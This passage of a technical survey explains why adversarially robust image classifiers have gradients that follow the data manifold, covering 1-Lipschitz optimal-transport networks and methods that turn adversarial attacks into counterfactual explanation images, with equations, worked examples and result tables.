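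At each image x, the directions along the surface form a flat space, the tangent space. Any small change u then splits into a part along the surface and a part u_off at right angles to it. A model f is off-manifold robust if changes of the second kind affect it little, relative to changes in general:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\right]} \le \rho$$

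The smaller ρ is, the more robust the model is off the manifold. For very small random noise, ρ equals the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the manifold. Suppose an image has just two values, and real images vary only in the first. If the gradient is (3, 1), ρ is 1/(9 + 1), or 0.1. Off-manifold robustness is therefore the same property as having a gradient that lies along the manifold.

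### The gradient of an ideal classifier

Srinivas and colleagues next asked what the gradient of the best possible classifier would look like. Such a classifier knows exactly how probable each image is within each class, and outputs the true probability p(y|x) of class y given image x. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \log p(x \mid y) + \log p(y) - \log p(x)$$

The middle term doesn't depend on the image, so it disappears from the gradient, leaving the gradient of log p(x|y) minus the gradient of log p(x). Ganz and colleagues built their diffusion targets from the same difference. The gradient of a log density is called a score. The score for all images, ∇ₓ log p(x), is an average of the class scores weighted by p(y|x). Srinivas and colleagues argue that each class's score lies along the manifold because the class distributions define the manifold. If so, any linear combination of these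 scores also lies along it, including the ideal classifier's gradient.

There is a complication, because the density is zero everywhere off the surface and its logarithm is undefined there. They therefore work with slightly noisy images, for which the score has a simple form. If D(x) is the best guess at the clean image behind a noisy image x, the score is (D(x) − x)/σ². Let D_y(x) be the best guess by someone who also knows that the class is y. Subtracting one score from the other cancels x:

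$$\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x) = \frac{D_y(x) - D(x)}{\sigma^2}$$

The ideal gradient for "dog" is thus the difference between two guesses at the clean picture, one made knowing that it shows a dog and one made without knowing this. Each guess is an average of real images, so the difference should contain whatever makes a picture look more like a dog.

The subtraction also removes whatever is unrelated to the class. Srinivas and colleagues divide each image into a signal, the smallest set of pixels that carries all the information about the label, and a distractor, the rest. If cats and dogs appear in the same kinds of rooms, both guesses contain the same room and it cancels, so the ideal gradient falls only on the animal. Srinivas and colleagues hypothesize that people find a gradient meaningful exactly when it lies on the signal.

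The derivation holds only if the classes share a surface. If cats and dogs instead lay on separate surfaces some distance apart, as Freiesleben assumed when he explained why small changes to photographs cause errors, the ideal gradient at a cat photograph would point off the surface of cats, across the gap towards the dogs. The change might still look like a dog to people. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) points out that when classes overlap so that they cannot be told apart along the manifold, the best classifier must use off-manifold directions. If two kinds of photograph differed only by 0.01 in the brightness of one pixel, the ideal classifier would rely on that pixel, and an invisible change would fool it.

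### Why training for robustness would have this effect

Common robustness methods penalise sensitivity in every direction alike, so it isn't obvious why they should produce gradients that follow the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues answer with a simple form of robust training, which adds the squared length of the gradient to the classification loss. That length splits exactly into two parts:

$$\lVert \nabla_x f \rVert^2 = \lVert \nabla_x^{\text{on}} f \rVert^2 + \lVert \nabla_x^{\text{off}} f \rVert^2$$

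Lowering the on-manifold part makes classification worse, because the network must respond to differences between real images to tell them apart. The off-manifold part can be lowered without this harm. In the example with two values, the second value never varies, so training can set its weight to zero without misclassifying any photograph. Ordinary training doesn't push that weight to zero, which leaves a weight that an attacker can use.

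According to *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), Srinivas and Fleuret showed in 2021 that one can arbitrarily alter an ordinary network's gradients without changing its loss or accuracy. One way is to add the same function of the image to every class score. This changes the gradient of every score but not the probabilities, which depend only on differences between scores.

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, offer an explanation that does not rely on a manifold. The damage an ℓ∞ attack does grows with the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components, so training against the attack penalises that sum and favours gradients concentrated on few pixels. For example, the gradients (3, 4) and (5, 0) have the same ℓ2 length, but their absolute values add up to 7 and 5. For networks with one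 hidden layer, Lunk and colleagues proved that a close relative of adversarial training selects, among the optimal classifiers, one that balances keeping this sum small on average against keeping complexity low. The result holds in the limit where the attack budget shrinks to zero and the network and dataset grow infinitely large.

It also assumes that images of every kind have some probability, which conflicts with the idea that images lie on a thin manifold. The two explanations could both be partly right, but sparsity can't explain everything. Santurkar and colleagues generated their pictures with networks trained against ℓ2 attacks. The corresponding penalty is the gradient's ℓ2 length, which is the same for (3, 4) and (5, 0), so it doesn't favor the sparser gradient. A sparse gradient also looks tidier whether or not it falls on features people use.

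### Three regimes of robustness

To test their explanation, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 using several methods, including gradient penalties, randomized smoothing and adversarial training against ℓ2 attacks. For each method, they varied the strength of the robustness objective from none to extreme. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, which compressed each image to 128 numbers and then reconstructed it. They then changed images by a fixed amount along or off the estimated manifold and measured how much each classifier's outputs changed.

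No ideal classifier exists for photographs, so they compared the classifiers' gradients with the score instead, which they estimated with an independent diffusion model. They measured the similarity with LPIPS, which uses the internal activity of an image network to estimate how similar two pictures look. Averaged over ten training runs, the results fell into three regimes.

| Regime | Sensitivity off the manifold | Sensitivity along the manifold | Accuracy | Similarity of gradient to score |
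|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly robust | high, but falling | roughly constant | high | low, but rising |
| Well matched ("Bayes-aligned") | low | roughly constant | still high | highest |
| Excessively robust | low | falling | falls steeply | falls |

The explanation predicts this order. Robust training first removes sensitivity that classification doesn't need, and accuracy drops once training starts to remove sensitivity that classification does need. The pattern was similar across training methods. On ImageNet-64, a version of ImageNet with smaller images, similarity to the score also rose and then fell. On full-size ImageNet it only rose, but there the researchers used existing networks, none of which was excessively robust.

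In another experiment, they placed the letter "A" above or below a handwritten digit as a known distractor. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network.

The sensitivity measurement, however, is easier to satisfy than the definition. A random nudge along the manifold is spread over 128 directions, while one of the same size off the manifold is spread over the other 2,944. If both kinds of nudge changed the output equally, about 96% of the gradient's squared length would still lie off the manifold. For most of the gradient to lie along the manifold, nudges along it would have to change the output about five times as much as nudges off it. The finding that the balance shifts with training is sound, but the point where the two sensitivities cross isn't the point where gradients begin to lie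 on the manifold.

### Is there a best budget?

Srinivas and colleagues advise against making a network more robust than the ideal classifier, but they don't give a specific perturbation budget. The peak on CIFAR-10 was found with one small architecture. A larger network can withstand attacks while losing less accuracy, so it might peak at a higher budget.

Generated pictures seem less sensitive to the training budget than the gradient measurements are. Santurkar and colleagues found that doubling the budget on CIFAR-10 from 0.5 to 1 gave almost the same results. Their ImageNet network generated convincing pictures of many classes even though it was only 45% accurate, some 30 points below an ordinary ResNet-50. *MAGIC* (2022) could still synthesise images with a "quasi-robust" classifier, trained with a low budget so that it stayed accurate. Kaur and colleagues got their most coherent objects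 at the highest noise level, where smoothed networks are least accurate. A broad range of budgets therefore seems to work for producing recognisable features, though a budget that suits one purpose can be wrong for another.

The ideal classifier may not be a robust one either. In the artificial task that Tsipras and colleagues used for their proof, one feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, and thousands of others are each weakly correlated with it. Averaging the weak features gives nearly perfect accuracy, but an attacker can reverse them all with tiny changes. Any classifier that is at least 99% accurate on this task has a robust accuracy of at most 19%. Adversarial training instead produces a classifier that relies on the one dependable feature and is right 95% of the time.

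This task has no off-manifold directions, because the data vary in every direction, and no distractor, because every feature helps predict the label. Srinivas and colleagues proved that the ideal classifier's gradient lies on the signal. A small attack still defeats that classifier, and adversarial training here moves the classifier away from the ideal. On photographs, both effects probably occur, with training first removing useless sensitivity and later removing the classifier's use of faint but genuine clues.

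### Similarity to the score and relevance to people

The score measures which changes would make an image more probable. For a photograph of a monkey in snow, these include changes that make the snow more like snow. The ideal classifier's gradient is a difference between two scores, but the experiments compared gradients with a single score. On CIFAR-10, Srinivas and colleagues added up the gradients of all the class scores before making the comparison. The network's probabilities do not determine this sum, because adding the same function to every class score changes the sum but not the probabilities. They justify the comparison by noting that scores and ideal gradients lie on the same manifold, and they list the lack of a better stand-in for the ideal classifier as a limitation.

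LPIPS measures human perception only indirectly. It was checked against human judgements of similarity between image patches, which are very different from gradients plotted as images. Nobody in these experiments marked the parts of a photograph they used to classify it, as ClickMe players did, or said what class a gradient suggested to them.

The signal may also differ from what people use. Snow helps to predict "snow monkey", so for an ideal classifier the snow is part of the signal, even if people recognize the animal by its face. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that the division can fail with many varied classes, because backgrounds then carry information about the label. This probably applies to ImageNet. Attacks on a network closer to the ideal classifier could therefore fall partly on the background, as they do for the most accurate networks that Linsley and colleagues tested.

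The explanation is also local, covering only very small changes near real images, whereas generating a dog takes hundreds of steps. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied images that networks classify confidently but that are far from any photograph. Starting from random noise, they followed the gradient until the network gave a class more than 90% probability, then counted the directions in which the resulting images varied. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 directions. By the same measure, real photographs of a class varied in about 10.

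Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have fewer directions, but even the most robust confidently assigned vast numbers of images to classes that people would not. Only the few classes with the fewest directions produced images that somewhat resembled the class. Because the search stops at 90%, its results keep much of the noise they started from, which raises the count. Even so, the results show that a network can have sensible gradients around photographs and still classify noise as a cat.

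### Tabular data

There is little evidence outside images. *Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?* (Senthilkumar, 2024), a bachelor's thesis, compared small networks trained on either handwritten digits or California housing data, which has eight variables. For each network, a search changed an example until the network put it in another class. One version of the search stopped just past the decision boundary, and the other continued to where the example was most typical of the new class according to the network. The table gives the average distance from the changed examples to their 100 nearest real examples of that class, so lower is better.

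| ℓ∞ training budget | Digits: accuracy | Digits: at the boundary | Digits: beyond it | Housing: accuracy | Housing: at the boundary | Housing: beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 0.437 | 0.390 | 85.7% | 1.673 | 2.358 |
| 0.05 | 98.3% | 0.416 | 0.262 | 84.0% | 1.390 | 2.632 |
| 0.1 | 98.4% | 0.411 | 0.236 | 81.0% | 1.224 | 2.884 |
| 0.3 | 96.9% | 0.412 | 0.221 | 77.1% | 1.196 | 2.762 |

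The two datasets use different distance measures, so distances can be compared only within a dataset. For digits, robust training brought the changed examples closer to real ones in both versions of the search, most clearly beyond the boundary. For housing, it brought them closer at the boundary but moved them farther away beyond it. Senthilkumar suggests that robust training had shifted the region each network scored as most typical of a class away from the real data.

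The off-manifold explanation suggests that robust training will help less on tabular data. If housing data vary in most of their eight directions, training has little useless sensitivity to remove, and a network can become more robust only by ignoring variables that matter. The loss of almost nine points of accuracy at the largest budget fits this, but Senthilkumar tested only one tabular dataset, used networks of ten hidden units, and did not measure how many directions the data vary in.

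## Networks whose nearest adversarial example lies on the way to the other class

Robust training tends to make attacks look meaningful, but it doesn't guarantee this for any particular image. In *Achieving Robustness in Classification Using Optimal Transport with Hinge Regularization*, Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2021) trained networks whose output can change only slowly as the input changes, using a loss based on optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one collection of points onto another. *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues, 2022) proves that if such a network reached the exact minimum of its loss, the smallest change that flips its answer would move the image straight towards a member of the other class.

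### A limit on how fast the score can change

A function f is 1-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than the distance its input moves:

$$|f(x) - f(z)| \le \lVert x - z \rVert_2 \quad \text{for all } x, z$$

Suppose a 1-Lipschitz classifier f answers "cat" when f(x) is above zero and "dog" when it is below, and gives a photograph a score of 3. The score can fall by at most 1 for each unit of ℓ2 distance the image moves, so the image has to move at least 3 units to change the answer. In general, |f(x)| is a lower bound on the size of any successful attack, while PGD gives only an upper bound on the size of the smallest one.

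The bound guarantees that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a network confidently wrong about an image stays wrong throughout the guaranteed distance.

Most ordinary networks also have some limit on how fast their output can change, but the usual estimate multiplies the limits of all the layers and is far too high, which makes the guaranteed distance tiny. A 1-Lipschitz network avoids this because each layer multiplies its input by a matrix that cannot lengthen any vector, so a chain of such layers cannot lengthen a change either. Serrurier and colleagues also replaced the usual activation function with one that sorts values in pairs, which preserves the gradient's length. Standard transformers have no such limit because their attention layers multiply the input by itself. The theory therefore doesn't cover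 networks like EVA-giant, where attacks mainly changed the background.

A 1-Lipschitz score may also fall much more slowly than the limit allows. The distance to the decision boundary is then larger than |f(x)|, and the gradient may not point towards anything meaningful. The distance equals |f(x)| when the score falls at the full rate all the way to the boundary, which the transport loss encourages.

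### Moving one class onto the other

The cat photographs and the dog photographs can be treated as two piles of earth of equal weight, each spread over the points where its photographs lie. A transport plan specifies which dog photographs receive the earth from each cat photograph. The optimal plan minimizes the average distance the earth travels. In the simplest case, it pairs each cat photograph with one dog photograph.

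For any 1-Lipschitz f, the score of a cat exceeds the score of its partner by at most the distance between them. The average cat score minus the average dog score therefore can't exceed the cost of any plan. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem states that the best function closes this gap completely:

$$\min_{\text{plans}} \; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - z \rVert_2 \;=\; \max_{f \text{ 1-Lipschitz}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_+}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P_-}[f(z)]$$

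Here P₊ is the distribution of cats and P₋ the distribution of dogs. For the two sides to be equal, every cat x and dog z paired by the optimal plan must satisfy f(x) − f(z) = ‖x − z‖. The score then falls by one unit per unit of distance along the whole line from the cat to the dog. At the cat, the gradient has length 1 and points directly away from the dog.

Maximising the difference in averages doesn't make a good classifier by itself, because the scores of the two classes can still overlap. On a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, which are easy to separate, Serrurier and colleagues found that this objective gave poor accuracy. They therefore added a hinge term:

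$$\mathcal{L}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P_-}[f(z)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_+}[f(x)] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\max(0,\; m - y f(x))\big]$$

The label y is +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. The two averages push the classes' scores apart, which tends to increase the guaranteed distances. The hinge term penalises any image whose score isn't on the correct side of zero by at least the margin m. With m = 1, a cat that scores 0.4 adds 0.6 to the penalty, while a cat that scores 1 or more adds nothing. The weight λ scales these penalties.

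Minimising the new loss is still a transport problem, but the plan may give extra weight to cat-dog pairs that lie close together, which are the hardest to tell apart.

### The propositions and their conditions

Serrurier and colleagues proved three results about a function f\* that minimises this loss exactly among all 1-Lipschitz functions. The results hold for all images except a set of probability zero.

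1. If the plan pairs x with z, then z = x − t∇f\*(x), where t is the distance between them for a cat and minus that distance for a dog. Following the gradient downhill from a cat therefore leads to its dog.
2. If the classes don't overlap and the margin is small enough, the point x − f\*(x)∇f\*(x) lies exactly on the decision boundary.
3. Under the same conditions, this point is the nearest adversarial example.

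The second result follows from the steady fall in the score. When the classes are separate and the margin is small, f\* classifies everything correctly, so the dog at the end of the line has a score of zero or below. The score of a cat x starts at f\*(x) and falls by one unit per unit of distance, so it reaches zero at a distance of exactly f\*(x). The Lipschitz limit prevents any smaller attack from succeeding, which proves the third result.

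The 2022 paper states the margin condition as m < 2ε, where ε is the smallest distance between the classes. This is too loose, because a 1-Lipschitz function can give two points scores of m and −m only if they are at least 2m apart. The margin can therefore be at most ε/2, as in the 2021 version of the separability result.

Freiesleben's definition already counts the nearest image with a different answer as a counterfactual, so the new part is the direction in which that image lies. Serrurier and colleagues define an image's counterfactual as the image paired with it in the transport plan, an idea from work on auditing algorithms for fairness. They cite a proof by de Lara and colleagues that counterfactuals defined this way can coincide with those of a causal model, when one is available. Under Serrurier and colleagues' definition, the attack follows the first part of the path from an image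 to its counterfactual.

### An example with four points

Suppose each image is a single number, with dogs at 1 and 2 and cats at 6 and 9. The nearest dog and cat are 4 apart, and we set the margin to half that gap, which is 2.

The function f(x) = x − 4 minimises the loss. The average cat score is 3.5 and the average dog score is −2.5, a difference of 6, which equals the average distance of the shortest transport plan. Every point is at least 2 from the boundary on the correct side, so the hinge term is zero. The cat at 9 has a score of 5 and the gradient is 1, so the formula moves it to 9 − 5 × 1 = 4, which is the boundary. The cat at 6 has a score of 2 and also moves to 4.

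A classifier that isn't 1-Lipschitz could label all four points correctly and still classify 8.9 as a dog. The nearest adversarial example for the cat at 9 would then be 0.1 away, among the cats.

However, the point at 4 is halfway between the nearest cat and the nearest dog, where there are no real images, so it isn't a dog. The cat at 9 has to travel 7 to reach its partner if it is paired with the dog at 2, or 8 if it is paired with the dog at 1. With the cat at 6 paired with the other dog, the total distance is the same either way, so the partner isn't unique.

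Reducing the margin to 1 makes the boundary ambiguous too. Any boundary from 3 to 5 gives the same loss, so the smallest change for the cat at 6 can be anything from 1 to 3. The propositions hold in each case, but the explanation "it would have been a dog if it had been this much smaller" depends on which minimiser training finds.

### The nearest member of the other class

The plan minimises the average distance over all pairs, so it may not pair an image with the nearest member of the other class. Suppose cat A is 3 from one dog and 4 from another, while cat B is 2 from the first dog and 9 from the second. Pairing A with the nearer dog gives a total distance of 3 + 9 = 12, and pairing it with the farther one gives 4 + 2 = 6. The optimal plan therefore pairs A with the farther dog, so the comparison that explains why A isn't a dog is chosen partly to shorten B's distance. Serrurier and colleagues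 acknowledge that these counterfactuals are the smallest changes only on average.

Straight-line paths are a further problem for images because every point on the line between two photographs is a blend of the two. For an exact minimiser trained on a finite set of photographs, the path from a cat to a dog would therefore fade in one particular picture of a dog. If the animals stand in different places, the halfway image looks like a double exposure. The theorem rules out attacks made of arbitrary noise, but it doesn't guarantee that the resulting image looks natural to people.

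### Attacks on trained networks

The theory describes an exact minimum, which training only approximates. Serrurier and colleagues tested the formula on two classes shaped as concentric snowflakes with intricate borders. For random points from both shapes, the step x − f(x)∇f(x) ended on the learned boundary, as the second result predicts.

The evidence from photographs is weaker. In the 2021 experiments, a transport network that detected eyeglasses in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, was 96.07% accurate on unaltered images, and an adversarially trained network was 98.04% accurate. If a single step along the gradient were always the best attack, slower attacks would do no better. This held at an ℓ2 size of 2, where the transport network's accuracy was 87.4% under a one-step attack, 88.8% under PGD and 88.6% under the attack of Carlini and Wagner. At size 5, the figures were 64.0%, 69.8%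 and 56.4%. Carlini and Wagner's attack found many successful changes that the single step missed, so the gradient no longer gave the best direction.

Still, the attacks on this network were easier to interpret than attacks on the other networks. They tended to erase glasses around the eyes and at the top of the nose, and they added structured noise in the same places for people without glasses. The changes that reached the boundary of the adversarially trained network were barely detectable. Networks with the same 1-Lipschitz design but a different loss needed more visible changes, which were sometimes meaningless. This comparison suggests that the transport loss makes attacks easier to interpret, beyond any effect of the Lipschitz limit, although the researchers judged the images by eye.

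In 2022, researchers followed the gradient to turn a handwritten 0 into a 5, and to open a mouth or add a mustache in CelebA faces. For the CelebA pictures they used steps of 5 to 20 times f(x)∇f(x), although a step of f(x)∇f(x) should reach the boundary. These pictures therefore show where the gradient leads, but they aren't the nearest adversarial examples that the theorem describes.

On photographs of cats and dogs in varied positions, the gradient mostly changed the colour of the eyes and the size of the nose. An exact minimiser would have gradually blended in one particular animal. The trained network seems to have learned differences between cats and dogs that hold across many animals. This gives a better explanation than the theorem guarantees, but the theorem does not show why it happens.

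The method didn't produce meaningful counterfactuals on ImageNet. Serrurier and colleagues suggest that a transport plan may be hard to define for every pair among 1,000 classes. For ImageNet, they also used a modified loss with one function per class, while their propositions concern two classes.

### Gradient maps as explanations

If the gradient points towards the other class, a plain map of its size at each pixel should explain the decision well. Serrurier and colleagues checked this with several automatic measures. Fidelity is how well the map predicts the drop in the network's score when random parts of an image are replaced with noise. Instability is how much the map changes between nearly identical images, and lower is better.

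| Dataset | Fidelity, transport network | Fidelity, ordinary network | Instability, transport network | Instability, ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothes) | 0.156 | −0.001 | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| CelebA, mustache | 0.244 | 0.052 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.091 | 0.080 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| ImageNet | 0.240 | 0.004 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

The transport networks did better in every row, though only slightly in fidelity for cats and dogs. Part of this advantage follows from their design, because a single gradient better describes a score that changes slowly than one that changes abruptly. Two other tests, which remove or restore the most important pixels, compared the gradient map with five more elaborate explanation methods. The gradient map ranked better for the transport network than for the ordinary one in two of the four comparisons, worse in one and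 the same in the other.

The comparison with people's ClickMe maps is more striking. On a scale where 1 is the level of agreement between people, a transport ResNet50 scored 0.54 and a version with twice as many parameters scored 0.57. A harmonized ResNet50 scored 0.44, while an ordinary ResNet50 and an adversarially trained one both scored 0.33. The transport networks were not trained on human maps, so the objection that training and testing used the same kind of data doesn't apply to them.

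Serrurier and colleagues describe their networks as more aligned with people than any others they tested. Several of the harmonized networks that Linsley and colleagues trained later scored higher, apparently on the same measure. The transport result remains the highest reported here for a network trained without human data, but it concerns gradients at the original image. Although the attack and the gradient change the same pixels for an exact minimiser, nobody has reported how much successful attacks on these networks overlap with the regions people mark.

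### The cost in accuracy

The transport ResNet50 was 67% accurate on ImageNet and the larger version 70%, compared with 75% to 76% for an ordinary ResNet50. Training took three to six times as long. On CelebA, the transport and ordinary networks differ widely on rare attributes, although their accuracy averaged over all the attributes looks comparable. The transport network detected 86% of mustaches, compared with 47% for the ordinary network, but it also falsely detected one on 24% of the other faces, compared with 1%. Only about 4% of the faces have a mustache, so roughly seven out of eight of its mustache detections would be wrong.

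Limiting how fast a network's scores change need not reduce its accuracy. Dividing an ordinary network's scores by its Lipschitz constant, if it has one, makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing any answer, but the guaranteed distances become tiny. Accuracy falls when training demands larger distances. For their ImageNet networks, Serrurier and colleagues set the margin to only 0.05 and gave the hinge term a weight of 500, while their cat and dog network had a margin of 18 and a weight of 10. An ImageNet photograph that just meets the margin has a guaranteed distance of 0.05, and the paper gives no figures for robustness on ImageNet. The 70% accuracy it reports there is therefore not that of a network that is provably hard to fool. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), which extends such guarantees to networks that label every pixel, describes direct control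 over the balance between accuracy and robustness as an advantage of this design.

The guarantee itself also has a gap, because the researchers estimated the limit for each convolutional layer of the 2021 networks with a formula that they say isn't a strict upper bound. The 2022 networks used the same software library, so the problem may affect them too. Newer designs enforce the limit exactly.

The largest of these is the network in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). Its weight matrices stay exactly length-preserving during training, and it replaces convolutions with one-position shifts of the image's features, which also preserve length. With 2 billion parameters, it was 57.0% accurate on ImageNet and provably correct on 41.2% of images for any change up to an ℓ2 size of 36/255. The best earlier 1-Lipschitz network in their comparison reached 52.3% and 40.7%, with 86 million parameters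 and additional synthetic training images. For changes up to size 1, the new design was 41.0% accurate and provably correct on 22.4% of images, up from 18.8% and 14.2%.

These guaranteed distances are small. An ℓ2 size of 36/255 equals changing one colour value of one pixel by 36 levels, and a size of 1 equals changing it from 0 to 255. Hu and colleagues trained with a different loss, with no transport term. Their results show that 1-Lipschitz networks can grow to billions of parameters and become more accurate, but not whether the nearest adversarial example for a network that large would lie in the direction of another class.

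## Turning attacks into counterfactual images

A transport network gives readable attacks because its designers trained it to do so. Most classifiers that people want to explain are already trained, and the smallest change that flips their answer is usually invisible noise. Researchers have tried to get informative images from attacks by penalising changes inside the network, making the network robust, using gradients from a separate robust network, or passing the image through a generator. The last two methods add a second model, which may introduce features that the explained classifier doesn't use.

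Researchers usually score counterfactual images for validity (whether the classifier gives the intended new answer), closeness (how little of the image changed) and realism (whether the result looks like a real photograph).

### Penalising changes inside the network

Elliott, Law and Russell (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, kept the ordinary attack and changed its distance. For an image x that the classifier labels i, let M(x′) be the score for i minus the highest score for any other class. The answer changes once M falls below zero. They minimise

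$$(M(x') - T)^2 + \lambda' \sum_{l} \lVert C^{(l)}(x') - C^{(l)}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert x' - x \rVert_2^2$$

where T is a target below zero (they used −2) and C⁽ˡ⁾ is the activity of layer l in the classifier itself. The middle term is the perceptual penalty. Their reasoning is that a tiny change to the pixels can grow at every layer of a deep network until it overturns the answer. Penalising the growth at intermediate layers blocks attacks that depend on it.

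The resulting changes are still invisible, but they fall on the object more often. To measure this, Elliott and colleagues turned each change into a blurred heat map and drew a box around its largest connected bright region. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the object's true box was at least half the total area the two covered. On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, the boxes were wrong for 46% of images without the perceptual penalty and 43% with it. Multiplying the change by the input gradient lowered the error to 41%, compared with 44% for the best of ten other heat-map methods. The true advantage may be slightly smaller, because Elliott and colleagues chose which layers to penalise using 1,000 images that were apparently among the 2,000.

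This method uses no second model, so whatever the heat map highlights comes from the classifier. One map for a lawnmower also highlighted the legs of the person behind it, a plausible sign that the network associates the two. However, the map shows only where the image changed. A person would see no difference in the altered photograph, which supports Freiesleben's doubt that a better distance measure would be enough to make attacks readable.

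### Attacking a robust classifier

Attacks on robust classifiers tend to add recognisable features of the new class, so another method is to attack such a classifier with a large budget. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, define the counterfactual for a target class t as the image within an ℓ2 budget ε that gets the highest confidence in t:

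$$x^{(t)} = \underset{\lVert z - x \rVert_2 \le \epsilon}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; p_t(z)$$

The search keeps changing the image, within the perturbation budget, as long as this raises the model's confidence in the new answer. The result may therefore include more changes than are needed to flip the answer.

Networks trained with ordinary adversarial training can still be highly confident about images unlike their training data, even when the images show nothing of the predicted class. Augustin, Meinke and Hein therefore combined adversarial training with attacks on unrelated images, taken from a large collection of tiny photographs, in a method they call RATIO. The network is trained to spread its confidence evenly over all classes on these images, even after an attack has changed them within its ℓ2 budget. This makes it hard for an attack to raise the confidence in a target class without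 adding features of that class.

The extra training also recovered some of the accuracy that networks usually lose when they are trained to be robust. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network classified 96.2% of unaltered images correctly and none under AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Adversarial training gave 90.8% and 70.4%, and the best-balanced RATIO network gave 93.5% and 70.5%.

This method is limited to explaining robust networks. Given Freiesleben's warning about substitute models, one cannot explain an ordinary network by training a robust one and attacking that instead.

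### Keeping the change on the object

An ℓ2 attack on a robust ImageNet network often changes the whole photograph, background included. In *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) replaced ℓ2 with the ℓ1.5 norm, which is computed by raising each absolute change to the power 1.5, adding the results, and raising the total to the power 1/1.5.

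A linear classifier shows why this helps. Within a given ℓp budget, the change that raises the score most moves each pixel in proportion to its weight raised to the power 1/(p − 1). In the mixed classifier from the 101-pixel example, the diagnostic pixel has weight 1 and the 100 background pixels have weight 0.1 each. An ℓ2 attack moves each background pixel one tenth as far as the diagnostic pixel, so the total change to the background is ten times the change to the object. An ℓ1.5 attack moves each background pixel one hundredth as far, which makes the two totals equal. An ℓ1 attack changes only the diagnostic pixel. Such changes are too sparse for photographs, where Boreiko and colleagues found that ℓ1 attacks turned single pixels extreme, unnatural colours.

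PGD doesn't suit the new norm because there is no efficient way to project an image back into an ℓ1.5 ball. Boreiko and colleagues used a Frank–Wolfe method instead. At each step, it finds the point in the allowed region that lies furthest in the direction of the gradient and moves the image part of the way towards it. Because the region is convex, the image never leaves it.

They compared the norms on a robust ResNet50 with 57.5% accuracy on ImageNet. Realism is hard to score automatically, because a method that changes nothing gets a nearly perfect Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). They therefore averaged the FID over two sets of images, ordinary ImageNet photographs and unusual photographs that need real changes before they resemble ImageNet. They also showed 94 sets of results to 18 machine-learning researchers, who marked which pictures were realistic, which contained meaningful features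 of the target class, and which showed subtle but understandable changes.

| Norm | FID (lower is better) | Realistic | Meaningful | Subtle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 22.6 | 23.5% | 37.5% | 34.7% |
| ℓ1.5 | 14.8 | 38.2% | 63.1% | 49.1% |
| ℓ2 | 15.5 | 33.8% | 64.0% | 41.5% |

Boreiko and colleagues report that the ℓ1.5 images did better than the ℓ2 images on realism and subtlety, by statistically significant margins, with no real difference in meaningfulness. Participants called even the best method's images realistic less than 40% of the time.

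### Borrowing a robust network's gradient

*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) introduces DVCE, a method that steers a diffusion model to explain ordinary ImageNet classifiers without retraining them.

1. Add noise to the original photograph, up to the halfway point of a 200-step process.
2. Estimate the clean image behind the current noisy one.
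3. Compute which change to the noisy image would raise the classifier's confidence in the target class on this estimate, and which would bring the estimate closer to the original by ℓ1 distance.
4. Scale both directions to a standard length, combine them with fixed weights, and shift the next, slightly less noisy image accordingly.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no noise is left.

The scaling in step 4 lets the same settings work for different photographs and classifiers. An earlier method, Blended Diffusion, needed new settings for each image.

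With an ordinary classifier, these steps hardly change the picture. The gradient is too noisy, even though the classifier sees only denoised images. DVCE therefore also computes the gradient w of a robust network, the ResNet50 of Boreiko and colleagues, and compares it with the gradient v of the classifier being explained. If the angle between them is at most 30°, the method uses w. If it is larger, the method projects w onto a cone of 30° around v, which gives the direction

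$$u = \cos(30^\circ)\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert} + \sin(30^\circ)\,\frac{w_\perp}{\lVert w_\perp \rVert}$$

where w⊥ is the part of w at right angles to v. Every direction inside the cone raises the explained classifier's confidence, at least for a small enough step.

In an image with nearly 200,000 values, two loosely related gradients are almost at right angles, so the projection will usually apply. The explained classifier's gradient then supplies cos²(30°), or 75%, of the squared length of the direction, and the robust network supplies 25%. The explained classifier's share may be mostly the noise that had failed to change the picture by itself, and the visible features could come largely from the robust network's 25%.

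Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues used DVCE with three ordinary networks to turn an image of one building into a stupa or a church. For all three, DVCE mostly changed the roofs and towers, which may mean that the networks use the same features. But the same robust network guided the changes each time, so the results would probably be somewhat similar even if the classifiers used different features.

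The scores don't resolve this question because they come from the robust ResNet50, for which DVCE omits the cone. The table's first column gives the classifier's average confidence in the target class. Lower is better for ℓ2 distance, LPIPS and FID. The last three columns come from a study with 20 participants.

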